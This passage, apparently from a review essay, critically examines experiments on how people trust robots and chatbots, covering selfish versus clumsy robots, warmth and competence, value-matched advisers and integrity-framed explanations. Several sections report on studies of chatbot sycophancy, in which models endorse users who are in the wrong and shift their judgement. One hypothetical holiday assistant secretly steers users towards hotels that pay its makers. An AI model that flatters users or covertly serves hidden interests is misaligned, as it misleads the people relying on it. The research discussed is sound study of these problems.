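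The same data may understate how effective a denial can be. Nagy excluded people who misremembered the robot's decisions in the last two rounds, among others. Exclusions removed 7 of the 21 people whose selfish robot had denied keeping its coins, and 14 of the 101 others with a selfish robot. Some of the seven may have answered wrongly because they believed the denial, in which case the analysis left out people the denial had fooled.

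Studies disagree about whether apologies repair trust in a robot. A table in Nagy's thesis lists three earlier studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they did not, one in which an apology damaged it further, and two in which the outcome depended on timing. Esterwood and Robert (2022) argue in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* that researchers know little about which repair strategies work with robots because the research is fragmented.

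### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement about which failures hurt more comes from asking "more" on different scales.

| Experiment | What the participant did | Effect on ratings | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game, Robinette's team | Shared coins with a robot or kept them | Clumsiness hurt performance trust more, selfishness moral trust | Less sharing with the selfish robot |
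| Kox and colleagues | Followed a guide past explosives | Benevolence recovered after an error but fell after a choice | Not measured |
| Alarcon and colleagues | Lent money to a maze runner | Poor skill hurt ability ratings most | No clear difference in lending |
| Sebo and colleagues | Competed with a robot for points | Highest after an apology for a mistake | More retaliation after a deliberate act |

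The ratings conflict less than they seem to. A failure tends to do most damage to the kind of trust it bears on, so whether poor skill or selfishness looks worse depends on whether researchers ask about ability or morals. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found the same pattern. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports that moral trust fell significantly after a staged violation, while the fall in performance trust was not significant. However, its statistics imply only 14 participants, and the fall in performance trust came close to significance, so it is weak evidence that moral trust fell further.

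The behavioural results are harder to reconcile, and the tasks probably account for much of the difference. In the coin game, the player's best choice depends directly on whether the robot will share. Alarcon and his co-authors suggest that the maze task depended so heavily on the runner's performance that people may not have cared why the money was short. They also concede that a robot that keeps money may have confused people, and participants who couldn't imagine it wanting money may not have seen its behaviour as selfish.

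People also need to know why a robot failed before they can respond to the reason. The students in Kox's study reacted to the unexplained explosion mainly as a failure of ability, and their views of the partner's benevolence diverged only after it explained the failure. In every round, participants could see Pepper's decision to keep its coins, and Echo announced its intentions aloud. The maze runner gave no clue to why it returned too little. On this reading, the integrity failure in the maze was weak because participants could not identify it, and a clearer one might have reduced their lending.

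### Values as a forecast

A sceptic could accept that people react badly to selfish robots but argue that they don't care about a robot's values. On this view, a player cares about what the robot will do next, and its motives are useful only because they help her predict that.

A mathematician who slips up in simple addition is still a good mathematician, but a student who cheats in one exam gets a reputation as a cheat, however many others he sat honestly. Sebo and Nagy both give the usual explanation, that even very capable people make mistakes, so one mistake is poor evidence of incompetence. People expect someone of low integrity to behave well or badly depending on the incentives, but they expect someone of high integrity never to cheat, so a single case of cheating is strong evidence of low integrity.

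A selfish robot can be expected to lose its partner points again whenever their interests conflict, whereas a clumsy one may improve. Suppose two robots have each lost their team 100 points a round in three of the last ten rounds. One took red circles because of a fault, and a repair will reduce its errors to one round in ten. The other took a pink triangle whenever it found one. Over the next ten rounds, the clumsy robot will lose the team about 100 points. The selfish robot will lose the team 300 points if triangles are as common as before, 600 if they are twice as common, and none if there are no triangles left.

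A player who cared only about points should therefore prefer the clumsy robot when there are triangles to find and the selfish one when there are none. If the sceptic is right that values matter only for predicting what a robot will do, people should be happy to work with a selfish robot on a task where it has nothing to gain. This could be tested, but none of the experiments above included such a task.

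Kox's results fit the sceptic's view less well than one might think. A sensor too weak to detect one explosive will presumably be too weak to detect the next, whereas a guide that takes risks only when time is short should be safe on a mission without a deadline. The error was arguably the stronger reason to expect another failure, but it was the choice that did lasting damage to the partner's ratings. The sceptic can reply that the damage was to ratings of benevolence and integrity, and that a student might well conclude that her partner hadn't put her first and still not expect more explosions. The two explanations made no clear difference to whether students said they would take the partner on another mission.

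Retaliation against Echo is better evidence that motives matter for their own sake. Participants who immobilised the robot gained about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for those who took the extra points, and immobilising Echo did not stop it from using its next power-up against them. Stopping the opponent from shooting had some value in a competition, but that value was the same whether Echo had blundered or gloated. Many of those who immobilised it said they had wanted revenge. They might also have hoped to teach it a lesson, in which case they were partly trying to influence its future behaviour. In any case, punishing a robot is different from refusing to rely on it, and someone who would retaliate against Echo in a game might still follow its advice about a route.

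Even if the sceptic is right, a robot's values still matter, because its record can't replace them. A robot that has only worked on tasks where its interests and its partner's agreed may have a perfect record and still let her down the first time their interests conflict. The holiday assistant that Manzini and colleagues describe could book flights faultlessly for years, then steer its user towards a hotel that had paid its makers for access.

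### Holding the forecast constant

To test whether people care about a robot's values apart from what those values indicate about its future results, an experimenter would have to offer them a clumsy robot and a selfish robot that they expect to produce equally good results. The search game makes the robots' past losses equal, which is not enough to make people expect the same from both in future.

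The robots' gains should match, as should the team's losses. A clumsy robot could pick up a triangle by accident and receive the same 100 points as one that took it on purpose, so that a player who resented falling behind would do so equally in both cases. Both robots would also need to show the same skill, perhaps on a separate task, because a robot that picks out triangles on purpose shows an ability that a clumsy one does not. Afterwards, both should say equally little or give the same apology. Otherwise the experimenter may measure the effect of the apology, as could have happened with Kox's two explanations.

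Players' expectations of how each robot will perform in future are the hardest part to control. The experimenter could tell players that each robot will bring back a gold star in 60 per cent of the remaining rounds and a bad target in the rest, and then make sure that this happens. But players might not believe this about a robot they had just seen cheat. The experimenter would therefore need to ask them before each round how likely a gold star was, pay them for accurate answers, and compare the robots only where their forecasts for the robots matched.

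Accepting either robot's score earns a player 20 points a round on average, because there is a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 100. A player who expects this of both robots but accepts only the clumsy one's score gives up an average of 20 points in each round with the selfish one to avoid relying on a selfish partner. To rule out the possibility that she is punishing the robot, discarding its score must not affect its private gains.

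The answer might differ between attitudes and behaviour. If players accepted both robots' scores equally often but rated the selfish one lower for benevolence, values would affect trust without affecting reliance. If players also expected less of the selfish robot whenever the experimenter did not say how the robots would behave later, the sceptic's account would explain their reliance but not their attitude.

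Changing the task would be a further check, since the same priorities can be harmful in one job and harmless in another. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) used a similar design. Its 400 participants judged a drone's competence and attitude to risk in one task, then decided whether to let it work alone on mapping and on fighting fires. An experimenter could do the same with a robot known to be selfish, giving it something to gain in only one of the new tasks.

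## Chatbots that are competent, warm or agreeable

Pepper's partners could judge its motives because they saw what it did with its coins. People who use a chatbot can usually judge it only by its words. Unlike a pump controller, which gives its operator little more than an output, a chatbot greets its users, adopts a tone, refers to what they said earlier, expresses sympathy, and agrees or disagrees with them.

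Such behaviour in a person is some evidence of benevolence, since a colleague who listens carefully often cares how things turn out. But a company can set a chatbot's tone with a few lines of instructions, whatever else it has designed the chatbot to do. The holiday assistant that steers its user towards hotels that pay for recommendations could therefore still be charming.

Agreement is just as easy to produce. People tend to trust machines that share their values, and a chatbot that takes a user's side in a quarrel may seem to share that user's values. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used a test that describes the same quarrel from each side in turn. A chatbot that tells both parties they are not at fault is probably siding with the user in each case.

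Sycophancy is researchers' term for excessive agreement or flattery. It differs from warmth, because a chatbot can kindly tell a user that she is wrong.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

Psychologists often sort first impressions into warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence (the ability to achieve one's goals). In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied both qualities in a chatbot that used Google's Gemini 2.0 model, to learn what makes people trust a chatbot and what makes them anthropomorphise it (attribute human qualities to it).

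The 115 participants had an average age of 21. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence. Each person tried all nine combinations, with two exchanges for each, on one topic: biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

The other 57 used a chatbot whose cognitive and affective empathy varied in the same way. Cognitive empathy is understanding someone's point of view, and affective empathy is sharing their feelings. If a student is upset about a break-up, a chatbot might show cognitive empathy by working out that she is afraid of losing mutual friends, and affective empathy by writing that it feels sad with her.

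After each combination, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. They answered one question about how much they trusted it, and rated closeness by choosing from pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. The table shows the average change in each rating when a quality rose from minimal to maximal.

| Quality | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
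| Competence | +2.31 | +3.02 | +0.41 | No clear effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.53 | +0.76 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.87 | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | No clear effect | +0.27 | +0.49 |

Competence had nearly four times as much effect on trust as warmth did. The researchers' instructions moved ratings of competence by 2.97 points and ratings of warmth by 2.83, so the difference in trust was not because they had varied competence more strongly.

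Warmth may have raised trust partly by making the chatbot seem more capable, since participants rated the warmest version 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. The instructions also defined warmth to include trustworthiness and sincerity, so the warm chatbot may have differed in more than friendliness. The effect of cognitive empathy is even harder to interpret, because raising it increased ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80 points but ratings of its ability to take the user's perspective by only 0.31. Participants may simply have found its answers better.

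Almost all the effect of warmth on trust came from the increase from minimal to medium warmth. Maximal warmth produced no more trust than medium warmth, so coldness seems to have lowered trust more than extra warmth raised it. Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but they found no significant interaction between warmth and competence.

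The experiment did not measure whether the chatbot's answers were correct or whether anyone would act on them. Participants may have been right to distrust a chatbot that was instructed to be incompetent.

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* and also found that competence mattered more than human-likeness. Trust in ChatGPT correlated most strongly with its perceived expertise (0.55) and had no significant correlation with how human it seemed (0.14). One student said she felt tricked when ChatGPT tried to seem human.

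### Choosing a partner in a coin game

A machine can also show warmth through its actions. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, had people play a computer game with AI agents that could not talk. Two players, each with their own colour, move around a small room collecting coins. In the original version, every coin is worth one point to whoever collects it, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses two points.

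The researchers trained selfish agents, which valued only their own score, and prosocial agents, which also valued their partner's. They made a clumsy version of each by overriding half of its moves. As expected, players rated the prosocial agents as warmer and the agents whose moves were not overridden as more competent.

In the first experiment, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds with the four agents, earning ten cents a point, and said which agents they preferred. They preferred agents they had rated as warm. Competence counted slightly against an agent, and people liked the clumsy selfish agent better than the skilled selfish one. This makes sense because a skilled selfish agent takes more of the player's coins. A second experiment, with 99 people and a scoring system in which nobody could lose points, had similar results.

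Stated preferences may not match what people do, so in the third experiment 301 people each played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each step up in an agent's rated warmth roughly doubled the odds that the person would choose to play with it again, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 68 per cent. The agent's rated competence made no significant difference to this choice.

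McKee and colleagues compared how well different kinds of information predicted this choice, using a measure of fit from 0 to 1. The fit was 0.10 for the player's score in the first round, 0.19 for which of the four agents the player had met, and 0.24 for the ratings of warmth and competence.

These figures are consistent with players pursuing their own interests. A score from one minute of play depends partly on luck and on the player's own skill. A player who sees the agent pass up her coins learns more about how it will behave in the next round, so her warmth rating may predict its behavior better than the score does. However, this may not fully explain the choices, because the agent's type largely determined its behavior but predicted choices less well than the ratings did. Emotion may explain some of the difference. Players described anger at the selfish agents and guilt about exploiting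 the prosocial ones, and one wanted to erase a selfish agent from the game. Rating an agent just before choosing may also have led players to choose consistently with their ratings.

Warmth was informative in the coin game because a prosocial agent gave up points whenever it left a coin for its partner. A chatbot's maker gives up nothing when the chatbot uses kind words, so people who have learnt from each other that warmth is a sign of good intentions may wrongly assume the same of chatbots.

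### Chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

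They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined they had written one of these posts, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised what the writer had done. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot based on GPT-4o and discussed it over eight rounds.

In the live conversations, people whose actions the chatbot had endorsed were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined cases, they were 43 and 62 per cent more convinced and 21 and 28 per cent less willing. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read criticism.

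In the live conversations, people rated the agreeable chatbot's responses about 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The questionnaire measured moral trust and performance trust separately, as the one in the robot search game did, and both were 8 or 9 per cent higher for the agreeable chatbot. Agreement therefore made the chatbot seem better at its job as well as kinder. Performance trust also rose in the imagined cases, where the forum had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, so by the forum's standard people put more trust in the worse advice.

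The comparison was extreme, however. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, before the user had described what happened. A user might reasonably distrust a chatbot that condemned her whatever she told it. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference arose because people liked agreement and how much because they disliked blame. It also can't show which chatbot distorted people's judgement more, because nobody knew who had been in the right. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

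Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, with three other versions. One was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent, and the strongly sycophantic one 9 per cent.

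Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people per version in each study, a small advantage could have gone undetected. The ordinary version was also fairly sycophantic. It agreed with the user's stated view on one set of opinion questions 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the objective version and 90 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

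These results suggest that a chatbot loses more trust by challenging its users than it gains by flattering them further. They also show that people can trust a more accurate system less. However, the participants had little chance to notice its accuracy, because policy opinions and complaints about noisy neighbours involve few facts that a chatbot could get wrong. Neither the quality of the finished emails nor how often people changed their opinions differed significantly between versions.

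Sycophancy can do more harm when a task has a right answer. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help on a technical task made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions. They also cite work by Rathje and colleagues in which political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

Distrust did not protect people from sycophancy. In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, especially on moral questions, but an endorsement changed their view of the conflict about as much when they believed it came from an AI. Endorsements had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. In the live conversations, people called the agreeable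 chatbot objective or unbiased about as often as they did the critical one, so few of them can have recognised the flattery.

Some users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT. In about 1 per cent of them, users reported that sycophancy had damaged their trust, and one said ChatGPT's praise had convinced them that a project would succeed. About 10 per cent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and some users compared it to therapists' methods. People who post about a chatbot's flattery are not typical users, so these proportions are weak evidence about other users.

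Most of the experiments lasted a single session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, a 2026 paper on five studies, reports longer-term harm to people's relationships. In one of the studies, people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks.

### What people look for in financial advice

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the style of financial advice while keeping the recommendation the same. They wrote advice on eight decisions, such as whether to buy travel insurance, in three styles: the neutral analysis typical of an AI, the measured tone of a financial planner, and the chatty, anecdotal manner of an online forum. Some of the 285 American participants saw a correct label for the source, some saw a false one, and some saw none. Each participant rated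 four pieces of advice.

Participants rated how knowledgeable the source seemed, how clear, well reasoned and relevant the message was, whether the advice seemed harmful or misleading, and whether it acknowledged risks. They also rated the advice's overall quality, whether they would trust it, and whether they would feel comfortable following it (which the researchers call intended reliance).

Kapadia and colleagues modelled these ratings as a chain in which the four specific judgements predict overall quality, quality helps predict trust, and trust helps predict intended reliance. The totals below combine the direct and indirect links in their published figures. For example, when the source of the advice seemed one standard deviation more knowledgeable, the trust rating was about 0.41 standard deviations higher, other things being equal.

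| Judgement of the advice | Link with trust | Link with intended reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Source seems knowledgeable | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Message is clear, well reasoned and relevant | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Advice seems harmful or misleading | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Advice acknowledges risks | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The same judgements predicted trust and intended reliance, in the same order. Trust was the best single predictor of intended reliance (0.59), followed by overall quality (0.21). But people gave all these ratings at the same time, and trusting advice is hard to distinguish from feeling comfortable following it. Someone who liked a piece of advice could have rated it highly on everything. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about what causes trust, and they don't measure what people would do with their own money.

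The effects of style are better evidence because the researchers assigned the styles. Compared with the AI style, the forum style made the message seem clearer and more relevant, and the advice less harmful or misleading. But it also made the source seem less knowledgeable. These effects largely cancelled out, and people trusted the two styles about equally. The planner's style did better than the AI style on all three judgements. When participants ranked the three styles, 47 per cent put the planner's first, 29 per cent the forum's and 24 per cent the AI's. A chatbot can imitate a planner's style without having a planner's training or legal duties.

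Only 7 per cent of participants, including those who saw no label, said the displayed source had influenced their ranking. In the earlier ratings, however, labelling advice as an expert's had made the source seem more knowledgeable and the message itself seem better. No question covered whose interests the advice served, so a planner who earned a commission on travel insurance could have scored well on all of them.

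### Trust in the answer, or in the chatbot

Competence appears to do little to increase emotional trust. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel (2025) had 30 students solve visual puzzles beside a lamp-like robot that pressed a button to indicate its own answer. When the robot was always right, seven of ten students said they would trust its solution to a difficult problem, compared with one of ten when it was mostly wrong. But only one of the 30 said they would trust it to be there for them when they needed support. The paper reports that in an earlier study with the same robot, attentive movements increased both kinds of trust, and participants took its attentiveness as a sign of ability. The puzzle study was small, and its task gave students little reason to expect support from the robot.

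Warmth can therefore affect trust in a machine's answers as well as people's relationship with it, but the effect on trust in the answers seems limited. Kadambi and colleagues found a modest increase in trust, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like style had no clear effect on performance trust or on people's judgement of a conflict. These results are compatible because Cheng's team compared a warm style with a neutral one, and in Kadambi's experiment nearly all the gain came from reducing coldness, with no clear benefit from warmth beyond a medium level. The evidence is stronger that agreement changes trust in the answers, since it raised ratings of the chatbot's ability and changed what people believed about their own conduct.

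Kadambi's single question about trust could not separate confidence in the chatbot's answers from liking the chatbot. A better test would have a warm and a neutral chatbot give the same answers, some right and some wrong, and count how many right and wrong answers people accepted from each chatbot. If warmth only made people like the chatbot more, they would accept the same answers from both. If they accepted more wrong answers from the warm one, its friendliness would be causing overreliance, even if they said they trusted both equally.

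## AI advisers that share a user's reasons or conclusions

The reasons a chatbot gives for its advice may reveal more about its priorities than its friendly tone does. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who puts her family first and asks whether to accept a promotion that would leave her less time with her children. One adviser recommends declining because spending time with her children is how she cares for them. Another also recommends declining, but because it leaves her free for a bigger offer later. A third recommends accepting because the extra money is how she will care for her children in the long run.

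Suppose a parent wants to turn down a promotion for her children's sake. One AI adviser agrees that she should decline, but its reason is that she should hold out for a bigger offer. She could reasonably follow its advice today and distrust it next year, when the bigger offer arrives. A second adviser recommends taking the promotion for the children's sake. It shares her priorities, though she may think it has misjudged what her children need. Most experiments on explanations have tested whether reasons help people catch an AI's errors. The parent could also use an adviser's reasons to predict what it will recommend when her circumstances change.

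That works only if the stated reasons reflect whatever produces the recommendations. A language model can argue for either choice by appealing to family or to career, and Park and colleagues used one to write such arguments.

### Three advisers and eight dilemmas

The researchers recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, 45 per cent of whom asked chatbots for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week. Each person completed a 21-item questionnaire about values and then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set one value against another. The promotion was not one of them. In one dilemma, the participant's best friend, Maya, is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the participant is behind on an important presentation for work. Going to the party serves benevolence, and staying at home to prepare serves achievement. If a participant had scored higher on benevolence,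 the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that participant's values favoured.

Three AI advisers replied to every dilemma. A participant who ranked benevolence above achievement would have seen these replies about the party, here in shortened form:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matched | Go | Maya has always supported you and needs you there |
| Decision only | Go | Coping with a demanding schedule builds your reputation |
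| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for Maya means not turning up too exhausted to be warm |

Participants knew the advisers only by colour, but each adviser kept the same role throughout, so participants could learn what to expect from it. After reading the three replies to a dilemma, they chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own. They could not reject all three.

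The reasons-only adviser, which always recommended the opposite of what the participant's values favoured, received 40 per cent of the choices. The fully matched adviser received 31 per cent and the decision-only adviser 29 per cent. The reasons-only adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may like an adviser that shares their values but offers an alternative, somewhat like a devil's advocate. This would be an encouraging contrast to Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer chatbots that endorse their actions. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants were looking for an alternative.

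### Whether the reasons mattered

Participants could have produced almost the same percentages while ignoring the reasons. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked what they would do. Suppose that participants' own inclinations matched the inferred decision 60 per cent of the time, and that they always picked an adviser who recommended what they were inclined to do. The two advisers who recommended the inferred decision would split the 60 per cent, getting about 30 per cent each. The reasons-only adviser would get the remaining 40 per cent because it was the only one to recommend the alternative.

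People's inclinations plausibly often differed from what the questionnaire implied. Concern for others outranked personal success for 88 per cent of participants, and the preference for the reasons-only adviser seems to have been stronger in the four dilemmas where the two conflicted. In one of these, a pianist's friend expects her to play for free at a fundraiser, although the friend pays other performers and the event clashes with a paid engagement. A generous person could easily think the pianist should charge, but for most participants only the reasons-only adviser recommended this. It also argued that a clear fee would protect the friendship from resentment, which might appeal to a generous person who wanted to be paid.

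Participants may also have found it hard to tell the reasons apart. In a check before the experiment, 42 other people could usually identify the value behind a single reply. But when they compared two replies that made the same recommendation, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3 out of 5 on average. The fully matched and decision-only advisers differed only in their reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. If people found shared reasons attractive in themselves, they should have chosen the fully matched adviser more often.

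A fourth adviser, recommending the opposite decision for reasons the participant did not share, could have helped to show whether shared reasons mattered. The researchers had written such replies, but each participant saw only three of the four advisers. The fourth adviser and the reasons-only adviser would have recommended the same decision, so a preference for the reasons-only adviser would have been good evidence that shared reasons mattered.

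### Letting an adviser act

Participants then considered using the same advisers for six new tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job applicants to put forward. For each task, they chose which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. They also read about five friends who wanted advice, and chose whether to reply themselves or let an adviser draft a reply they could edit. They never saw what the advisers would produce.

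The table shows the percentage of choices in which participants refused every adviser, and how the remaining choices were divided.

| Role | Refused all | Fully matched | Decision only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma, after reading the replies | Not an option | 31 | 29 | 40 |
| Consult on a personal message | 11 | 41 | 30 | 29 |
| Consult on a task affecting others | 13 | 34 | 30 | 36 |
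| Draft advice to a friend | 27 | 38 | 32 | 29 |
| Act on a personal message | 37 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Act on a task affecting others | 40 | 32 | 34 | 34 |

Compared with the first part of the experiment, the balance between the reasons-only and fully matched advisers shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the fully matched one. Park and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it will decide on their behalf.

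The figures fit this explanation poorly. The fully matched adviser did best when participants wanted to consult someone about a personal message or have a reply drafted, and its advantage disappeared when the adviser would act alone. None of its leads in the new roles was statistically significant. A bigger difference between the two parts is that participants no longer saw any replies. If many had been choosing whichever recommendation they liked, their choices would become more even once they had only a general impression of each adviser to go by.

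The rise in refusals is much clearer. Participants refused every adviser in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult and 38 per cent of choices about whom to let act, although the six tasks were the same. The figure for drafting was 27 per cent, but the drafting tasks were different. Participants often refused every adviser even though one of those on offer had matched their measured values in both decisions and reasons.

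Participants had good reason to hesitate, because they had read the advisers' opinions on dilemmas but had not seen how well the advisers sorted job applications. An adviser that shares a user's priorities could still write a clumsy apology, which the user could not take back once it was sent. Some people may also feel that an apology should come from the person who owes it, but that can't be the main explanation, because people were about as reluctant to let an adviser divide money or moderate a forum.

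People with stronger priorities refused more often. The researchers divided participants into three groups by how far apart they had scored the competing values. The group with the widest gaps refused help with drafting 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the group with the narrowest. The difference was similar but smaller for consulting, and there was no clear difference for letting an adviser act. This analysis was exploratory, but people who are sure of what matters to them may have less use for an adviser. Lee and Moray's operators likewise used automation less when they were confident in their own control.

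All the new tasks were hypothetical, so nobody faced the consequences of what an adviser sent or decided. Accuracy was also undefined, because the dilemmas had no correct answers and the advisers produced nothing for the new tasks that anyone could judge. The experiment therefore can't show whether refusing an adviser was underreliance or good sense, or how people would choose between an adviser that shares their reasons and one that is more often right.

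### Telling writers what an AI values

Park and colleagues' participants had to work out each adviser's values from its replies. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) told people about an AI's values directly. The researchers worried that writing assistants draw people towards generic, Western phrasing, and hoped that people who knew about an AI's values would use more of their own words.

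The 149 participants, 73 from India and 76 from the United States, each wrote two short texts. The first was about a favourite food or festival. The second was either a piece about a favourite public figure or an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing a key.

The researchers described the AI's values by giving GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and showing its answers in bar charts. For example, GPT-4o rated family, friends and work as very important and politics as not important at all. The four groups did different things before writing.

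| Group | Before writing | Share of final text from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (40 people) | Answered the 15 questions | 36% |
| Summary only (39) | Saw the AI's answers | 24% |
| Survey, then summary (34) | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers | 30% |
| Survey, then comparison (36) | Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers beside their own | 32% |

Gao and colleagues report that seeing the AI's values reduced reliance by an average of 20 per cent. But only the summary-only group used significantly less AI text than the baseline group, and a test of all four groups together found no significant difference. The published statistics also imply that the main test treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

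Unlike the baseline group, the summary-only group had seen the summary and had not yet answered the survey. A fairer comparison is between the baseline group and the people who answered the survey before seeing the summary. Their use of AI text was 36 and 30 per cent respectively, which is not a significant difference. The larger fall, to 24 per cent in the summary-only group, may have come partly from not answering the survey first. Perhaps people who had just answered 15 questions were keener to save effort on the writing.

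The texts' content shows a similar pattern. The researchers found personal or specific detail in 60 per cent of the summary-only group's responses, compared with 39 per cent of the baseline group's. For example, one participant described an elf that left new pyjamas every Christmas Eve. The summary-only group's texts were also less alike than the baseline group's, but the texts of the two groups that took the survey before seeing the AI's values were more alike. The evidence for more individual writing therefore comes from one of the three groups.

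Among the 109 people who saw the summary of the AI's values, those whose answers differed more from the AI's used less of its text. The link came mainly from questions about social values. This pattern would be expected if people relied on the AI less because its values differed from theirs.

This is not evidence that the summary affected them more, because someone with different values might dislike the AI's suggestions without seeing a summary. The baseline group answered the same questions but saw no summary, so Gao and colleagues could have checked whether the link was just as strong in that group. They analysed only people who had seen one. They also left nationality out of this analysis, although Indian participants took 44 per cent of their text from the AI and Americans took 18 per cent. If the Indian participants' answers were closer to the AI's, nationality could account for the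 link. The people who saw the two sets of answers side by side, which made any difference obvious, reduced their use of AI text least.

No group read a message that the AI could be biased, or even a reminder at that point to use their own words, so a general warning might have worked as well as the summary. The summary was also a poor guide to the suggestions. When the researchers compared the suggestions with the AI's survey answers, they found that 70 per cent of the suggestions were neutral about the importance of family and nearly all were neutral about politics. A writer who had studied the charts closely would have had few suggestions to reject because of them.

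### Explanations that express integrity

An AI can also state its principles when it explains its advice. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024), 160 people estimated the calories in photographed meals with help from an AI agent. The simplest explanation gave the source of the nutritional data, the total and the agent's answer. Three longer versions each began with a statement about honesty, transparency or fairness.

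The honest version of the agent said that honesty was important, then described how unsure it was and what its confidence score meant. The transparent version described how the agent had reached its answer, for instance by finding a similar dish in its data. The fair version discussed possible bias. For one curry, it mentioned that the people who labelled the ingredients were all from Western populations and that none was a chef.

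Participants chose whether to rely on the agent's estimate or their own. The researchers counted trust as appropriate if a participant thought the agent was better at the task than she was, it was at least as good, and she chose its estimate. They also counted trust as appropriate if she thought she was better, was at least as good as the agent, and chose her own estimate. This is stricter than appropriate reliance, because the choice must also match what the participant believes. If she thought the agent was better but chose her own estimate and happened to be right, the researchers put the case in a separate category.

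Explanations about possible bias led to appropriate trust more often than those about honesty or transparency. But trust grew more, and recovered better, with the honesty explanations. In Mehrotra's preliminary report, *Building Appropriate Trust in AI* (2023), trust fell about 15 points when a wrong answer followed a right one, and about 35 points after two wrong answers in a row. People rated the honesty explanations highest in every round, and the gap widened after the two consecutive mistakes.

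The explanations that preserved the most trust were therefore not the ones that best matched trust to the agent's performance. A large loss of trust may be entirely appropriate after an agent gives two wrong answers in a row.

It is doubtful that the agent's apparent integrity was what mattered. The three longer explanations averaged between 125 and 130 words, compared with 55 for the simplest, and included more information about the agent's ability. In the curry example, all three gave an overall confidence of 62.5 per cent, but the simplest did not. The lack of chefs among the labellers is also a reason to doubt the calorie count, regardless of the agent's principles. An experimenter could isolate the effect of integrity by giving all participants the same facts and showing only half of the participants the opening statement of principle.

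Mehrotra and colleagues also define the agent's trustworthiness by how well it performs the task, so their measure can show whether people were right about its ability, but not whether they were right to think it honest or fair. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the developers of an unfair system could easily copy the sentence about fairness.

### "Trustworthy" and "reliable" as labels

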